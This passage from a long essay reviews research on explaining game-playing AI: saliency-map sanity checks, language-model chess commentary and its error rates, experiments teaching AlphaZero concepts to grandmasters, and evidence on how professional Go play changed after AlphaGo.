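These tests don't prove that the programs ignore tunnels or nearby enemies, because the maps may be unreliable. They also cover only two games and one type of network. But they revealed a failure in the maps that more observation would not have. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps only to suggest hypotheses, stated in a fixed form: certain objects are bright, so the program has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. Researchers can then change the objects and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

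### Maps of chess moves, and what a good map must do

*Explain Your Move* (2019) introduces SARFA, a method of making heat maps that show which pieces matter to a particular move. It removes pieces from the board and highlights those whose removal affects the chosen move specifically, rather than the evaluation of every move. In examples with Stockfish, SARFA highlighted only relevant pieces, while earlier methods highlighted pieces that had nothing to do with the move.

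The researchers also compared SARFA's maps with pieces that chess experts had marked as important. This is a better check than a few well-chosen examples, but it measures agreement with a human explanation. The experts could mark the pieces that matter for a typical human plan while Stockfish chose the move because of a long variation they had not seen. Perfect agreement would also disappoint anyone hoping to learn something new, because the maps would show experts only what they already knew.

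Another check requires no experts. Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replace the weights (internal settings) of a trained network with random numbers and compute the saliency map again. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the map shows how sensitive the output is to each input. The map is then (w₁, w₂), so it changes with the weights. If a map stays the same when the weights are random, it can't be showing what the network learned. They also train a second network on the same examples with shuffled labels and compare the maps.

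*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's weights or training data. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of this kind of test depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and the network had to respond to only one of them. A picture with a single object may be too easy a test, because almost any map will outline that object.

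A map that passes can still mislead. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that networks with opposite behaviour can receive identical scores from a large family of methods. These methods produce scores that add up to the difference between the network's output for the actual input and its output for some baseline. Suppose the only input is a number x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Network A computes x. Network B computes 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so x gets a score of 1 in both. But if x rises to 1.1, A's output rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.9. Similarly, a player can't tell from a high score for the space a pawn has gained whether to push the pawn further.

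*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that when features are correlated, scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions, while scores for groups of features can succeed. This is a reason to make claims about groups of pieces in chess.

### Commentary by language models

Language models can now write an explanation of any chess move in seconds. A model given a move to explain is in the same position as a human commentator, but with less knowledge of chess.

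In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) had six models explain moves from 325 positions to an imagined club player. They split the commentary into small claims and checked those that software can verify, such as whether a queen attacks a certain bishop. For 125 positions, they also measured how many of the ideas in expert annotations appeared in the commentary. Four of the models wrote a second set of commentaries with access to Stockfish and other chess tools.

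| Model | False claims, without and with tools | Expert ideas covered, without and with tools | Score for spotting bad moves, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% and 9.2% | 44.6% and 44.0% | 12.5 and 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% and 13.4% | 45.3% and 58.3% | 22.2 and 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% and 6.7% | 58.2% and 48.2% | 25.4 and 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% and 14.6% | 30.1% and 53.2% | 23.9 and 83.9 |

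The score in the last column runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model criticises most of the bad moves and few of the good ones. Without tools, the models largely failed to tell the two apart, so they could justify a blunder as readily as a strong move. With tools, they mostly had the engine's evaluation to guide them. Gemini's results with tools look worse than they should because it ran out of tool calls and wrote nothing for 29.8% of the positions.

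The true error rates may be higher. GPT-5.4 checked the claims with chess tools, and four players then judged 50 of them without knowing its verdicts. The players agreed with 83% to 94% of its "false" verdicts but only 14% to 57% of its "correct" verdicts, though there were just 15 "correct" verdicts in the sample.

Giving a language model an engine's output is therefore useful but not enough. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o both the engine's evaluation and the concepts that a move changed most. To measure those changes, they fitted concept vectors to Leela's activations for the parts of Stockfish 8's formula, such as king safety. Five players scored comments on 50 moves for correctness, from 0 to 1.

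GPT-4o's comments scored 0.36 when it worked alone, 0.43 with the engine's evaluation, and 0.60 with both the evaluation and the concepts. Comments by people on an internet forum scored 0.62. The share of comments that referred to illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 46% to 28% and then 20%. The share that misjudged long-term advantages stayed about the same (28%, 26% and 28%), so the concepts didn't help with the kind of idea AlphaZero is famous for. The method with concepts also included a list of all attacks on enemy pieces, which may account for some of the improvement.

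Kim and colleagues also had a language model grade commentary, using engine analysis. Hebbar and colleagues tested this grader on 451 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims were false. The grader still gave a third of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

Some researchers connect the language model to the engine's internal numbers. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) compares this with giving the model the engine's output as text. When the model received text, its training reward for commentary stayed flat, which suggests that the text leaves out information a commentator needs.

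Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built such a system, QUEEN, from a small language model and a Leela network. QUEEN plays at a Lichess rating of about 2700, close to the median grandmaster's. GPT-5.6-Sol graded QUEEN's explanations 4.45 out of 5 for fluency but only 2.76 for correct use of chess ideas. GPT-5.6-Sol gave its own explanations 3.61 for correct use of chess ideas, though models may grade their own work leniently.

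Bhaskar and colleagues also asked whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's move and then makes up a reason. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's network in 53.8% of 1,000 positions that had at least five nearly equal moves. So it doesn't simply copy, but it could still choose a move first and find a reason afterwards. When the two moves differ, QUEEN's explanation can hardly be the reason for Leela's move.

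A more demanding test is whether someone can work out the move from the explanation. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) had language models explain their moves in endgame puzzles, removed every direct mention of the move, and had other models guess it. On 50 puzzles, one of them correctly guessed 68% of the moves from the full explanation, 7% after the removal and 5% from the board alone, so nearly all the useful information in the explanations was the name of the move.

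Parfenova also found that mentioning standard endgame ideas can mislead. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned an expected idea made the model's move easier to guess, but the move was correct only 9% of the time, compared with 14% without such a mention. The models that guessed were poor chess players and often gave no usable answer, so stronger models might do better with the same explanations.

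### A procedure, with an invented example

These failures suggest a way of testing an explanation, whether it comes from a grandmaster or a language model:

1. Write the claim down before looking at the test positions, and state which result would count against it.
2. Find or build positions in which the claim predicts a different move, or a clear change in how much the network favours a move.
3. Add positions in which the same pattern is present but should make no difference.
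4. Write down what a rival explanation predicts, and run the same positions through an untrained network of the same design.
5. If scoring requires judgment, use judges who do not know where each explanation comes from.

Here is how this might work for a simple claim, using invented numbers. A strong player notices that Leela's network tends to put a white knight on d5, in the centre of the board, and explains that no black pawn can drive it away from there. The rival explanation is that the network tends to put knights in the centre wherever the pawns are.

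A black pawn attacks d5 only from c6 or e6. The tester collects 200 positions from games the player has not seen. In each one, the knight can go to d5, and Black has a pawn on a7 but none that can easily reach c6 or e6. The tester then makes two altered versions of each position by moving the a7 pawn. In one, the pawn stands on c7, where it can step forward to c6 and attack the knight. In the other, it stands on c5, which is on the same file, but it can't move back to c6.

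| Black's pawn | The player's claim predicts | The rival predicts | Average probability of the knight move | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a7 | High | High | 30% | 3% |
| On c7 | Clearly lower | About the same | 18% | 3% |
| On c5 | About the same | About the same | 27% | 3% |

The probability falls by 12 percentage points with the pawn on c7 but by only 3 with it on c5, so most of the drop comes from the threat to the knight, not just from having a pawn on that file. The rival explanation can't account for this. But the network still gives the move an 18% probability when the pawn can drive the knight away, so the player's reason explains only part of the preference. The untrained network shows no difference, so the effect comes from training.

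A few extreme positions could produce such averages, so the tester also counts the positions in which the probability is lower with the pawn on c7 than on c5. There are 150 of these among the 200. If the square made no difference, the count would fall between about 86 and 114 in 95% of such tests.

A computer can score a claim about pawns, but not a claim such as "the knight dominates the board". To test that kind of claim, the tester can give different explanations to separate groups of strong players, without naming the source, and ask them which of two moves the network rates higher in 40 new positions. Suppose the group given the player's explanation is right in 31 positions, the group given the rival's in 24, and a group given none in 23. Random guessing would average 20, but strong players can often guess a good move without an explanation. Luck alone would produce a gap at least as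 large as the one between the two explanations roughly one time in ten, so the test needs more positions.

An explanation that passes all these tests predicts what the network does, but the network could still arrive at the same preferences in another way. Testing whether it does requires changing its activations.

### When an unproved explanation is good enough

A player preparing for a tournament may care only whether an explanation leads to better moves, not whether it matches what the network computes. People taught chess for centuries with rules of thumb that nobody had checked against how players think.

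Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, judge explanations by this standard. A language model describes Stockfish's plan for a chess puzzle, and a player then tries to solve the puzzle using the description. At each of the opponent's turns, the test tries up to three replies and continues with the one the player handles worst. This catches descriptions that don't help once the opponent leaves the expected line.

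Language models stood in for human players on 100 puzzles. They played better when given descriptions based on the engine's lines, but descriptions based only on the names of the relevant concepts usually helped little. The raw lines generally helped more than descriptions of them, so the descriptions lost some detail. These results hold whether or not the descriptions match anything inside Stockfish.

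A false reason misleads people about when the advice applies. A player who believes that the rook's pawn advances only to support a direct attack will stop pushing it once the queens are off the board, and would have missed the plan in the AlphaZero win that Nielsen mentions.

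## Teaching people and measuring what they learn

The effect of an explanation on students has to be tested separately. Donald Michie set a standard for this in 1988 by dividing machine learning into three grades. A weak system gets better at its task as it receives more data. A strong system can also express what it has learned in a form people understand. An ultra-strong system can teach people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

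Later accounts differ on what the top grade requires. *Learning to Play* (2026) requires only that the system can teach its hypothesis to a person, and puts AlphaGo in the weak grade along with most of modern machine learning. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) requires that the person's performance improve. This second requirement is stricter, because a student may be able to repeat a rule but not use it.

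In Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson invited chess masters to play a queen against a rook defended by a tablebase, the same ending that Walter Browne struggled with a year later. Michie used this demonstration to illustrate the need for explanations, in a passage that *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) quotes at length. He saw a similar problem in learning programs that can't explain their decisions. He also thought explanations had to fit a "human window", set by how much a person can remember and work out.

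### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues ran the first experiment that met Michie's standard. A program learned rules from examples of a concept, and people who saw the rules classified new examples better. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, then tested whether such rules also help people play a game, and whether they can do harm. They compare two groups that study the same examples:

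explanatory effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If the result is negative, the explanation was harmful.

The researchers used noughts and crosses, where a "pair" means two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in up to three moves:

- **To win in one move,** complete a line.
- **To win in two,** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
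- **To win in three,** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, and that lets you win in two afterwards.

Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The participants were students at Imperial College, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online. Ai and colleagues think that the adults already knew the game too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

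The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns occupying territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but most people are unlikely to notice.

The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed the results of 58 whose scores on a first test were close to the average. These 58 were in two random groups of 29. That first test had 15 positions, five for each length of win. Both groups then practised on nine positions and saw the correct answers. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers adapted from MIPlain's rules. The final test used rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions.

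For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better than the other group (p = 0.028, meaning luck alone would produce such a large difference in about 3% of trials). For wins in one move, the explanations made no clear difference. For wins in three moves, the groups started level, but the group with explanations did worse after receiving them (p = 0.005).

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Testing three lengths of win makes a chance difference more likely, so a common correction multiplies each p-value by three. The corrected p-values are 0.015 for the harm and 0.084 for the benefit, which no longer meets the usual standard of 0.05. A further trial at the University of Bamberg was too small to add useful evidence, because its analysis included only two people who received no explanations.

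Ai and colleagues explain the results with a "cognitive window". An explanation doesn't help if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly, which is the case for completing a line. It does harm if it is too complex for people to learn fully. They measure complexity by the number of possible programs that a learner would have to choose from. For a program of n clauses (single rules), this number is

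mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n),

where m is the number of patterns a clause can follow, p the number of basic terms and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. In this game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2. That makes 1,024 possible programs with two clauses, about a million with four, and 34 billion with seven, the number MIPlain needed for wins in three moves.

Participants' written descriptions of their strategies suggested a limit of two clauses for the people recruited online and four for the Bamberg students. But the researchers used the same experiment to estimate these limits and to confirm the theory, so the theory still needs testing on another game. It is plausible, because somebody who remembers only that the first move should make one pair will often make the wrong pair.

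The explanations had little effect on how well the people recruited online could describe the strategy. For wins in two moves, 2 of 37 descriptions from people who received explanations were good, compared with 1 of 33 from people who did not. Testing students only on their descriptions may therefore miss an improvement in their moves.

### Rules for checkmate with bishop and knight

In chess, a king, bishop and knight can force checkmate against a lone king. This can take 33 moves even with perfect play, and some grandmasters have failed to do it in a game. No student could memorise the whole tablebase for this ending.

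In *Building an Intelligent Tutoring System for Chess Endgames*, Guid, Možina and colleagues describe a computer tutor that teaches this ending with no more than 11 rules. The team at the University of Ljubljana, which included Michie's former co-author Ivan Bratko, derived the rules from a tablebase by a partly automatic method. Each rule gives a goal to aim for when certain conditions hold. The student must be able to reach the goal within a set number of moves, which the team can adjust to the student's level.

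The rules don't produce the fastest checkmate, because they are kept short enough to learn. But according to the team, they lead to checkmate within the fifty moves allowed even if the student takes the slowest route to each goal.

While the student plays, a search checks whether each move leads towards the current goal. The tutor gives different feedback for a bad move than for one that misses the goal but still brings checkmate closer. It also estimates how well the student has mastered each rule. Students can practise against the computer with only basic hints.

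There is little evidence so far on how much students learn from these rules. A pilot experiment with students and a separate review by experienced chess trainers both gave results that the team considered very positive. But when Guid and colleagues described the tutor in 2013, they had not yet evaluated its effect on learning.

A good test would be easy to set up. Students could play from random positions against a tablebase before and after using the tutor, while another group spent the same time with an ordinary textbook. The score would be the share of positions where they checkmate within fifty moves, so nobody would have to judge whether a move was good. But this would test only the teaching method, because chess players have long known how to win this ending.

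### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

Schut and colleagues tried to teach ideas that may be new even to the best players. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, filtered them, and tested prototypes of 13 on Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and one between 2600 and 2700. The published results don't identify the players by name. At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew the program well from working on AlphaZero research.

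Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, which no other participant studied, with four puzzles per concept in each test. Schut and colleagues sent them the puzzles to solve at home, in three phases:

1. The grandmasters spent two hours on 12 or 16 puzzles, writing down the move they would play and their thoughts about the position.
2. They spent one hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line of play and some alternatives. They received no explanation in words.
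3. They spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

This gave grandmasters who had three concepts about ten minutes per puzzle in each test and about five minutes to study each solution. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the tests and never told the grandmasters which ones shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes showed incorrect reasoning.

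| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 22 |

The 2023 version of the study gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The 2025 version gives 7 of 15 but still reports a rise of 6 points, which fits the 2023 figure.

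### One concept learned and one not

One grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four on the concept that includes AlphaZero's bishop move provoking a pawn to h6. The grandmaster chose the same move as AlphaZero in two of the new puzzles. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop to b3 to tie a black rook to the defence of a pawn before starting play on the other side of the board. In the other, the grandmaster moved a bishop to c6, which improved the piece and discouraged White from advancing a pawn.

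Schut and colleagues suggest that the grandmaster may have learned the concept. But before teaching, the average success rate at finding AlphaZero's move was 25%. A player with that success rate who learned nothing would still get at least two of four puzzles right about 26% of the time.

Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. In one puzzle before the teaching, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move but missed the queen move that was part of the plan. In a puzzle after the teaching, AlphaZero advanced a pawn to a4. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could answer with a rook move to try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing the pawn to weaken Black's position.

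Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster did not learn this concept, and suggest that teaching it may require more examples. The correct answer in the first test also shows that a player can choose AlphaZero's move without understanding the whole idea behind it.

### How certain the improvement is

If we treat every puzzle as a separate trial, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

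√(0.25 × 0.75 / 52 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 51) ≈ 0.092.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 18 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point rise runs from 4 to 40 points. On this calculation, luck alone is unlikely to explain the rise, but the improvement could be small.

However, answers from the same person are not independent trials, since one player may have been tired during the first test or especially quick to learn. If we treat each of the four players as one unit, the average rise is 23 points, with an interval from about 1 to 45. If the fourth grandmaster actually had 16 puzzles in the final test, the interval runs from −1 to 46, so whether the result meets the usual standard for statistical significance depends on a single puzzle.

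The first grandmaster accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. Without this player, the total rises from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, or from 32.5% to 48.7%. If each puzzle is treated as a separate trial, the interval for the difference becomes −5 to 38 percentage points. This shows how much the conclusion depends on one person, but not that the teaching failed, since leaving out the person who improved most always makes a result look weaker.

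That person's score of zero may have been partly bad luck. A player with a true success rate of 25% gets none of 12 puzzles right about 3% of the time, and would then average three correct answers in the second test without any teaching.

Schut and colleagues also analyse the results by concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, so the gain would be about seven standard errors above zero.

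That standard error can't be right. The gains are whole numbers that add up to 11, and the least spread-out pattern that fits the published counts is five concepts up by two puzzles, three up by one, three unchanged and two down by one. That pattern gives a standard error of 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still significant by the usual standard but much less convincing.

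### Other reasons why the scores could rise

The study had no control group of players who spent the same time on other puzzles. Schut and colleagues made such a comparison when they taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, but not when they taught people. The experiment therefore can't show whether the grandmasters learned the concepts or just benefited from three hours of practice with AlphaZero's positions and solutions.

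During that time, they could have noticed that the natural move was often wrong and that AlphaZero often chooses quiet moves and long plans. Schut and colleagues accept that the first two phases may have primed the players to look for such moves, though they argue that top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious. This is reasonable, but these players had initially missed AlphaZero's move in three quarters of the puzzles, so being a little more suspicious of the obvious move could have gained them several points.

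Differences in puzzle difficulty are a smaller problem. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, so neither test should have been systematically easier. One could still have been easier by chance, but the confidence intervals allow for that.

A larger problem is that the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't always the same as playing well. The researchers did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, because that would have left mostly tactical puzzles. In one drawn position, AlphaZero advanced a pawn to g4 and forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could have continued without risk and given a human opponent chances to make a mistake. Learning to copy AlphaZero here would raise a player's test score even though it would hurt their tournament results.

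The scoring may also have missed some learning. In the final test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong. Crediting these mentions would be fair only if the researchers also credited them in the first test.

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and write that statistical conclusions require a larger one. They chose top grandmasters because they suspected that only experts at the limits of human knowledge could learn ideas beyond it. These players had little time and each puzzle took a lot of work, so the study used few puzzles. The researchers gave each player different concepts because they could not tell in advance which ones people could learn. They showed AlphaZero's lines without commentary because a written explanation might have taught the players mistakes.

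These are good reasons for a first attempt. But because only one person studied each concept, the results can't show whether a concept is hard to learn or that particular player had trouble with it.

### A trial that would settle more

A better trial would compare prototypes with equally hard ordinary puzzles:

1. The researchers recruit players of similar strength and assign them at random to two groups. Beforehand, other players of that strength try all the puzzles, so that the researchers can match the sets for difficulty.
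2. Everyone takes a first test. One group then studies prototypes, while the other spends the same time on ordinary positions from the same program's games. Both see the program's lines of play.
3. Everyone takes a second test with new positions immediately afterwards, and a third one a month later. Within each group, different players get the test sets in a different order.
4. Engines that played no part in choosing the puzzles search each position deeply and score every move by how much it reduces the player's expected result. Any move that is about as good as the best one gets full credit.
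5. Judges who don't know which group a player belongs to assess the written reasons separately.

The tests should include ordinary positions as well as new examples of the concepts. If the group that studied prototypes does better only on the new examples, it has probably learned the concepts. If it does better by the same amount on all positions, the prototypes may just be good general training. The tests also need positions where the concept seems to apply but the obvious move is best, because players who have only learned to distrust obvious moves will do badly on them.

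The number of players depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between the groups' average scores, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × 7.85 × s² / d²

players, where s² is the variance of the scores within a group. Suppose each player solves about 40% of 12 concept puzzles. Luck on individual puzzles then adds 0.4 × 0.6 / 12 = 0.02 to the variance. If the players' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that adds another 0.01. For a difference of 10 points, n is 2 × 7.85 × 0.03 / 0.1², or about 47, which the table rounds up.

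| True difference between the groups | Players per group with 12 puzzles | Players per group with 24 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 12 | 8 |
| 10 percentage points | 48 | 32 |
| 5 percentage points | 189 | 126 |

The grandmasters' 22-point rise includes any effect of practice, which a control group would share. Ten points is therefore a more cautious guess for the effect of the concepts themselves, and detecting an effect of that size would require about 100 players in total. The trial should also cover many concepts, because a result based on three or four might not apply to others.

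Real games would show whether players apply what they learned outside the tests, but they are a much less sensitive measure. If the teaching made players 20 rating points stronger, their expected score against equal opponents would rise from 50% to 52.9%. If half of all games are draws, detecting that difference would take about 2,400 games per group, or 50 games from each of 48 players. A few hours of teaching would probably have a smaller effect. The researchers could also search the players' games for positions where one of the concepts applies and check whether the players who had studied it chose better moves there.

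Only a few dozen players have ratings above 2700, so most of the participants would have to be weaker grandmasters and masters. The trial could then show that people learn from the prototypes, but the world's best players might already know the ideas. To check, the researchers could give the first test to a few of those players.

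## What players learned from the machines after 2016

Since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, professional Go players have made engines part of their daily training. Their game records provide far more evidence than the experiment in which four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's puzzles, although nobody assigned the Go players to groups or controlled what they studied. The records show which moves players chose before and after 2016 but not which moves were better, so researchers use another engine to judge that.

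### How an engine grades a move

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded professional moves with KataGo. In each position, KataGo chose a move of its own and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the human's. Then

decision quality = 100% − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the human's move).

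If the two chances are 52% and 49.5%, the quality of the human's move is 97.5%.

On this scale, the same mistake counts for less in a one-sided position. If a mistake cuts a player's odds of winning by a third, the chance of winning drops from 50% to 40% in an even position, but only from 95% to about 93% when the player is far ahead. Average measured quality can therefore rise just because more games become one-sided early.

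Chess analysts often measure mistakes in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Losing 200 centipawns is a serious blunder in an even position but hardly matters in one that is already won. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) therefore relies mainly on an accuracy score that gives little weight to mistakes in decided positions. A player who always chooses the engine's top-ranked move scores 100%.

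These methods all treat the engine's choice as the best move. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), a study of 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, explicitly takes a gap of zero to mean both that the player copied the program's move and that the move was optimal.

Using an engine to measure the quality of players' moves becomes circular once the players study with that engine. Suppose two moves are equally good, but KataGo rates one of them a percentage point higher. Professionals used to play each move half of the time, and after studying with KataGo they always play the higher-rated one. Their average measured quality rises by half a point, although nobody has become stronger. Shin and colleagues measured a rise of about 0.6 points for most moves, so a bias of this size in most positions could account for nearly all of it.

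KataGo's errors would also distort the scores. A professional who overestimated the safety of ring-shaped groups as much as KataGo does would receive perfect scores for disastrous moves, and several other engines would score those moves the same way. Game results don't depend on an engine's evaluations, but they can't show whether all professionals have improved together, because the players would still win half of their games against one another.

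### Seventy years of professional Go

Shin and colleagues graded more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players had learned most from AI in that part of the game. The cutoff also limits the problem of one-sided positions.

The quality of professional Go play changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The researchers adjusted for differences between players, so the rise isn't just the result of stronger players replacing weaker ones. But the same adjustment could have hidden progress before 2016. If each new generation started at a higher level and stayed there, the method would attribute the improvement to the individual players and show no trend over the years.

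The researchers also looked for novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in their database contained. More than half of these novel moves came before move 10. The first novel move tends to come later in the game as old sequences accumulate, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier.

The next table shows the statistical model's estimates of how the quality of novel and non-novel moves changed. The estimates are in percentage points, relative to non-novel moves before superhuman programs arrived.

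| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as other moves, though they had been worse before 2016 and were still slightly worse afterwards. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, which may in turn have improved their decisions. But each game has only one novel move by this definition, or about one in 60 graded moves, so their extra improvement of 0.51 points adds less than 0.01 to the average for all moves. Novel moves themselves can therefore explain almost none of the overall rise, though players' willingness to try them may have accompanied improvement in their other moves.

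A single new idea can also produce many novel sequences. Once players start copying an unusual fourth move, their games soon enter sequences nobody has recorded, even if every later move is conventional.

### Copying and understanding

A player could score higher on KataGo's scale by memorising its moves, so Shin and colleagues ran several tests of whether memorisation could explain their results.

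| What they examined | What they found | How copying might still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, about 60% of the total | Quality still rose | Players may have copied its second choice or another engine's favourite |
| Moves 21 to 50 | Quality rose here too | Players may have memorised a sequence for one corner and used it on an unfamiliar board |
| Replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's choices | Quality rose | Players may have studied replies to common departures |
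| Novelty after adding 600,000 moves from engine games to the older records | The increase hardly changed | Players may have explored lines that engines avoid when playing each other |

The second test does not rule out memorisation. By move 21, 99% of games had left all earlier sequences behind, and no player can memorise the best move for every whole-board position after that. Players can still memorise joseki, which take place in one corner and can be used at many points in a game. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives an example from two games played in 1916 and 2017. They share their first three moves and then diverge, but the same five-move sequence later appears in the same corner at different points in the two games. A professional who had learned such a sequence from KataGo could play it at move 30 and score highly in a whole-board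 position nobody had ever seen.

The third test probably covers mostly very early moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice. If that rate applied to every move independently, only 1% of games would match KataGo's choice on all of the first five moves. The rate may be higher at the start, but many of the replies would still come in positions that players know well.

Together, these results make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings. Players may have learned general principles, a large collection of local sequences, or both. One could test this by removing every move that belongs to a local sequence found in engine games or recent textbooks and checking whether the remaining moves also improved.

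The evidence also covers only the early part of the game. The rise extended to move 50, but Shin and colleagues don't report one for moves 51 to 60, the last ten they graded. Games between Korean professionals last 216 moves on average, according to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*. Even if players understand openings better, their play in the later fights and endgames may not have improved.

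### Players with and without the programs

Players could not study with AlphaGo at home. Choi and colleagues found that move quality stayed fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. If AlphaGo's example alone had inspired players to improve, the improvement should have started straight after the match with Lee. According to Bilalić and colleagues' summary of Choi's results, quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at two points in less than two years.

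Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. They may have learned faster, used the programs more, or had fewer old habits to give up. Young professionals tend to improve anyway, so a fair comparison needs players of the same age from before 2017.

Another study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, which Bilalić and colleagues also summarise, looked at professionals whose military service in South Korea cut them off from the new open-source programs. Their play did not improve significantly, while players with access improved. Because the army, not the players' interest in AI, determined who had access, this is stronger evidence that the programs caused the improvement.

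However, soldiers also lose practice time, strong opponents and tournament games, so the effect of service itself must be subtracted from the difference between the groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that players with access improved by 1.5 points and soldiers by 0.3, a difference of 1.2. Suppose also that before anyone had the programs, soldiers fell 0.5 points behind players who were not serving. The programs would then account for the remaining 0.7 points.

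The study may also have missed a real improvement among the soldiers, because only a small share of professionals serve at any one time and improvement is harder to detect in a small group. An engine graded the moves, so soldiers might have scored lower partly because they had not learned its style of play. Games between returning soldiers and players of similar earlier strength would avoid this problem, because the better player would win more often.

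### Openings from 1600 to 2024

If AI had overturned human ideas about Go, the change should be visible in the opening. Beheim examined 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, 31,559 of them from 2016 or later. He mainly studied the first two moves, one by each player. Only 256 different pairs occur in the database, counting mirror images and rotations as the same, and the eight most common account for 90% of games.

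To measure change, he compared how often players chose each pair in successive periods, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a pair's share is p in one period and q in the next, and m is the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where each sum covers all pairs. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if players abandon every old opening for new ones. If there are just two openings, and their shares change from 50% each to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.07.

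The divergence jumped in 2018 but soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. Moves 3 to 5 followed a similar pattern. The jump was modest by historical standards. In the early 1930s, young professionals such as Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru tried a much wider range of new openings, most of which later disappeared. The main families of openings after 2016 were the same ones that players had established during the 20th century. Beheim concludes that AI brought "incremental rather than revolutionary" change.

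Programs that had never seen a human game came to play many of the same first moves as people, so centuries of human experience had evidently produced sound openings. This is good evidence against the strongest claims about human error, such as Ke Jie's remark that humans are "completely wrong".

The divergence measure compares each year with the one before, so it can return to a low level without players going back to their old openings. If players all switched to a new opening in 2018 and kept playing it, the divergence would rise once and then fall to zero.

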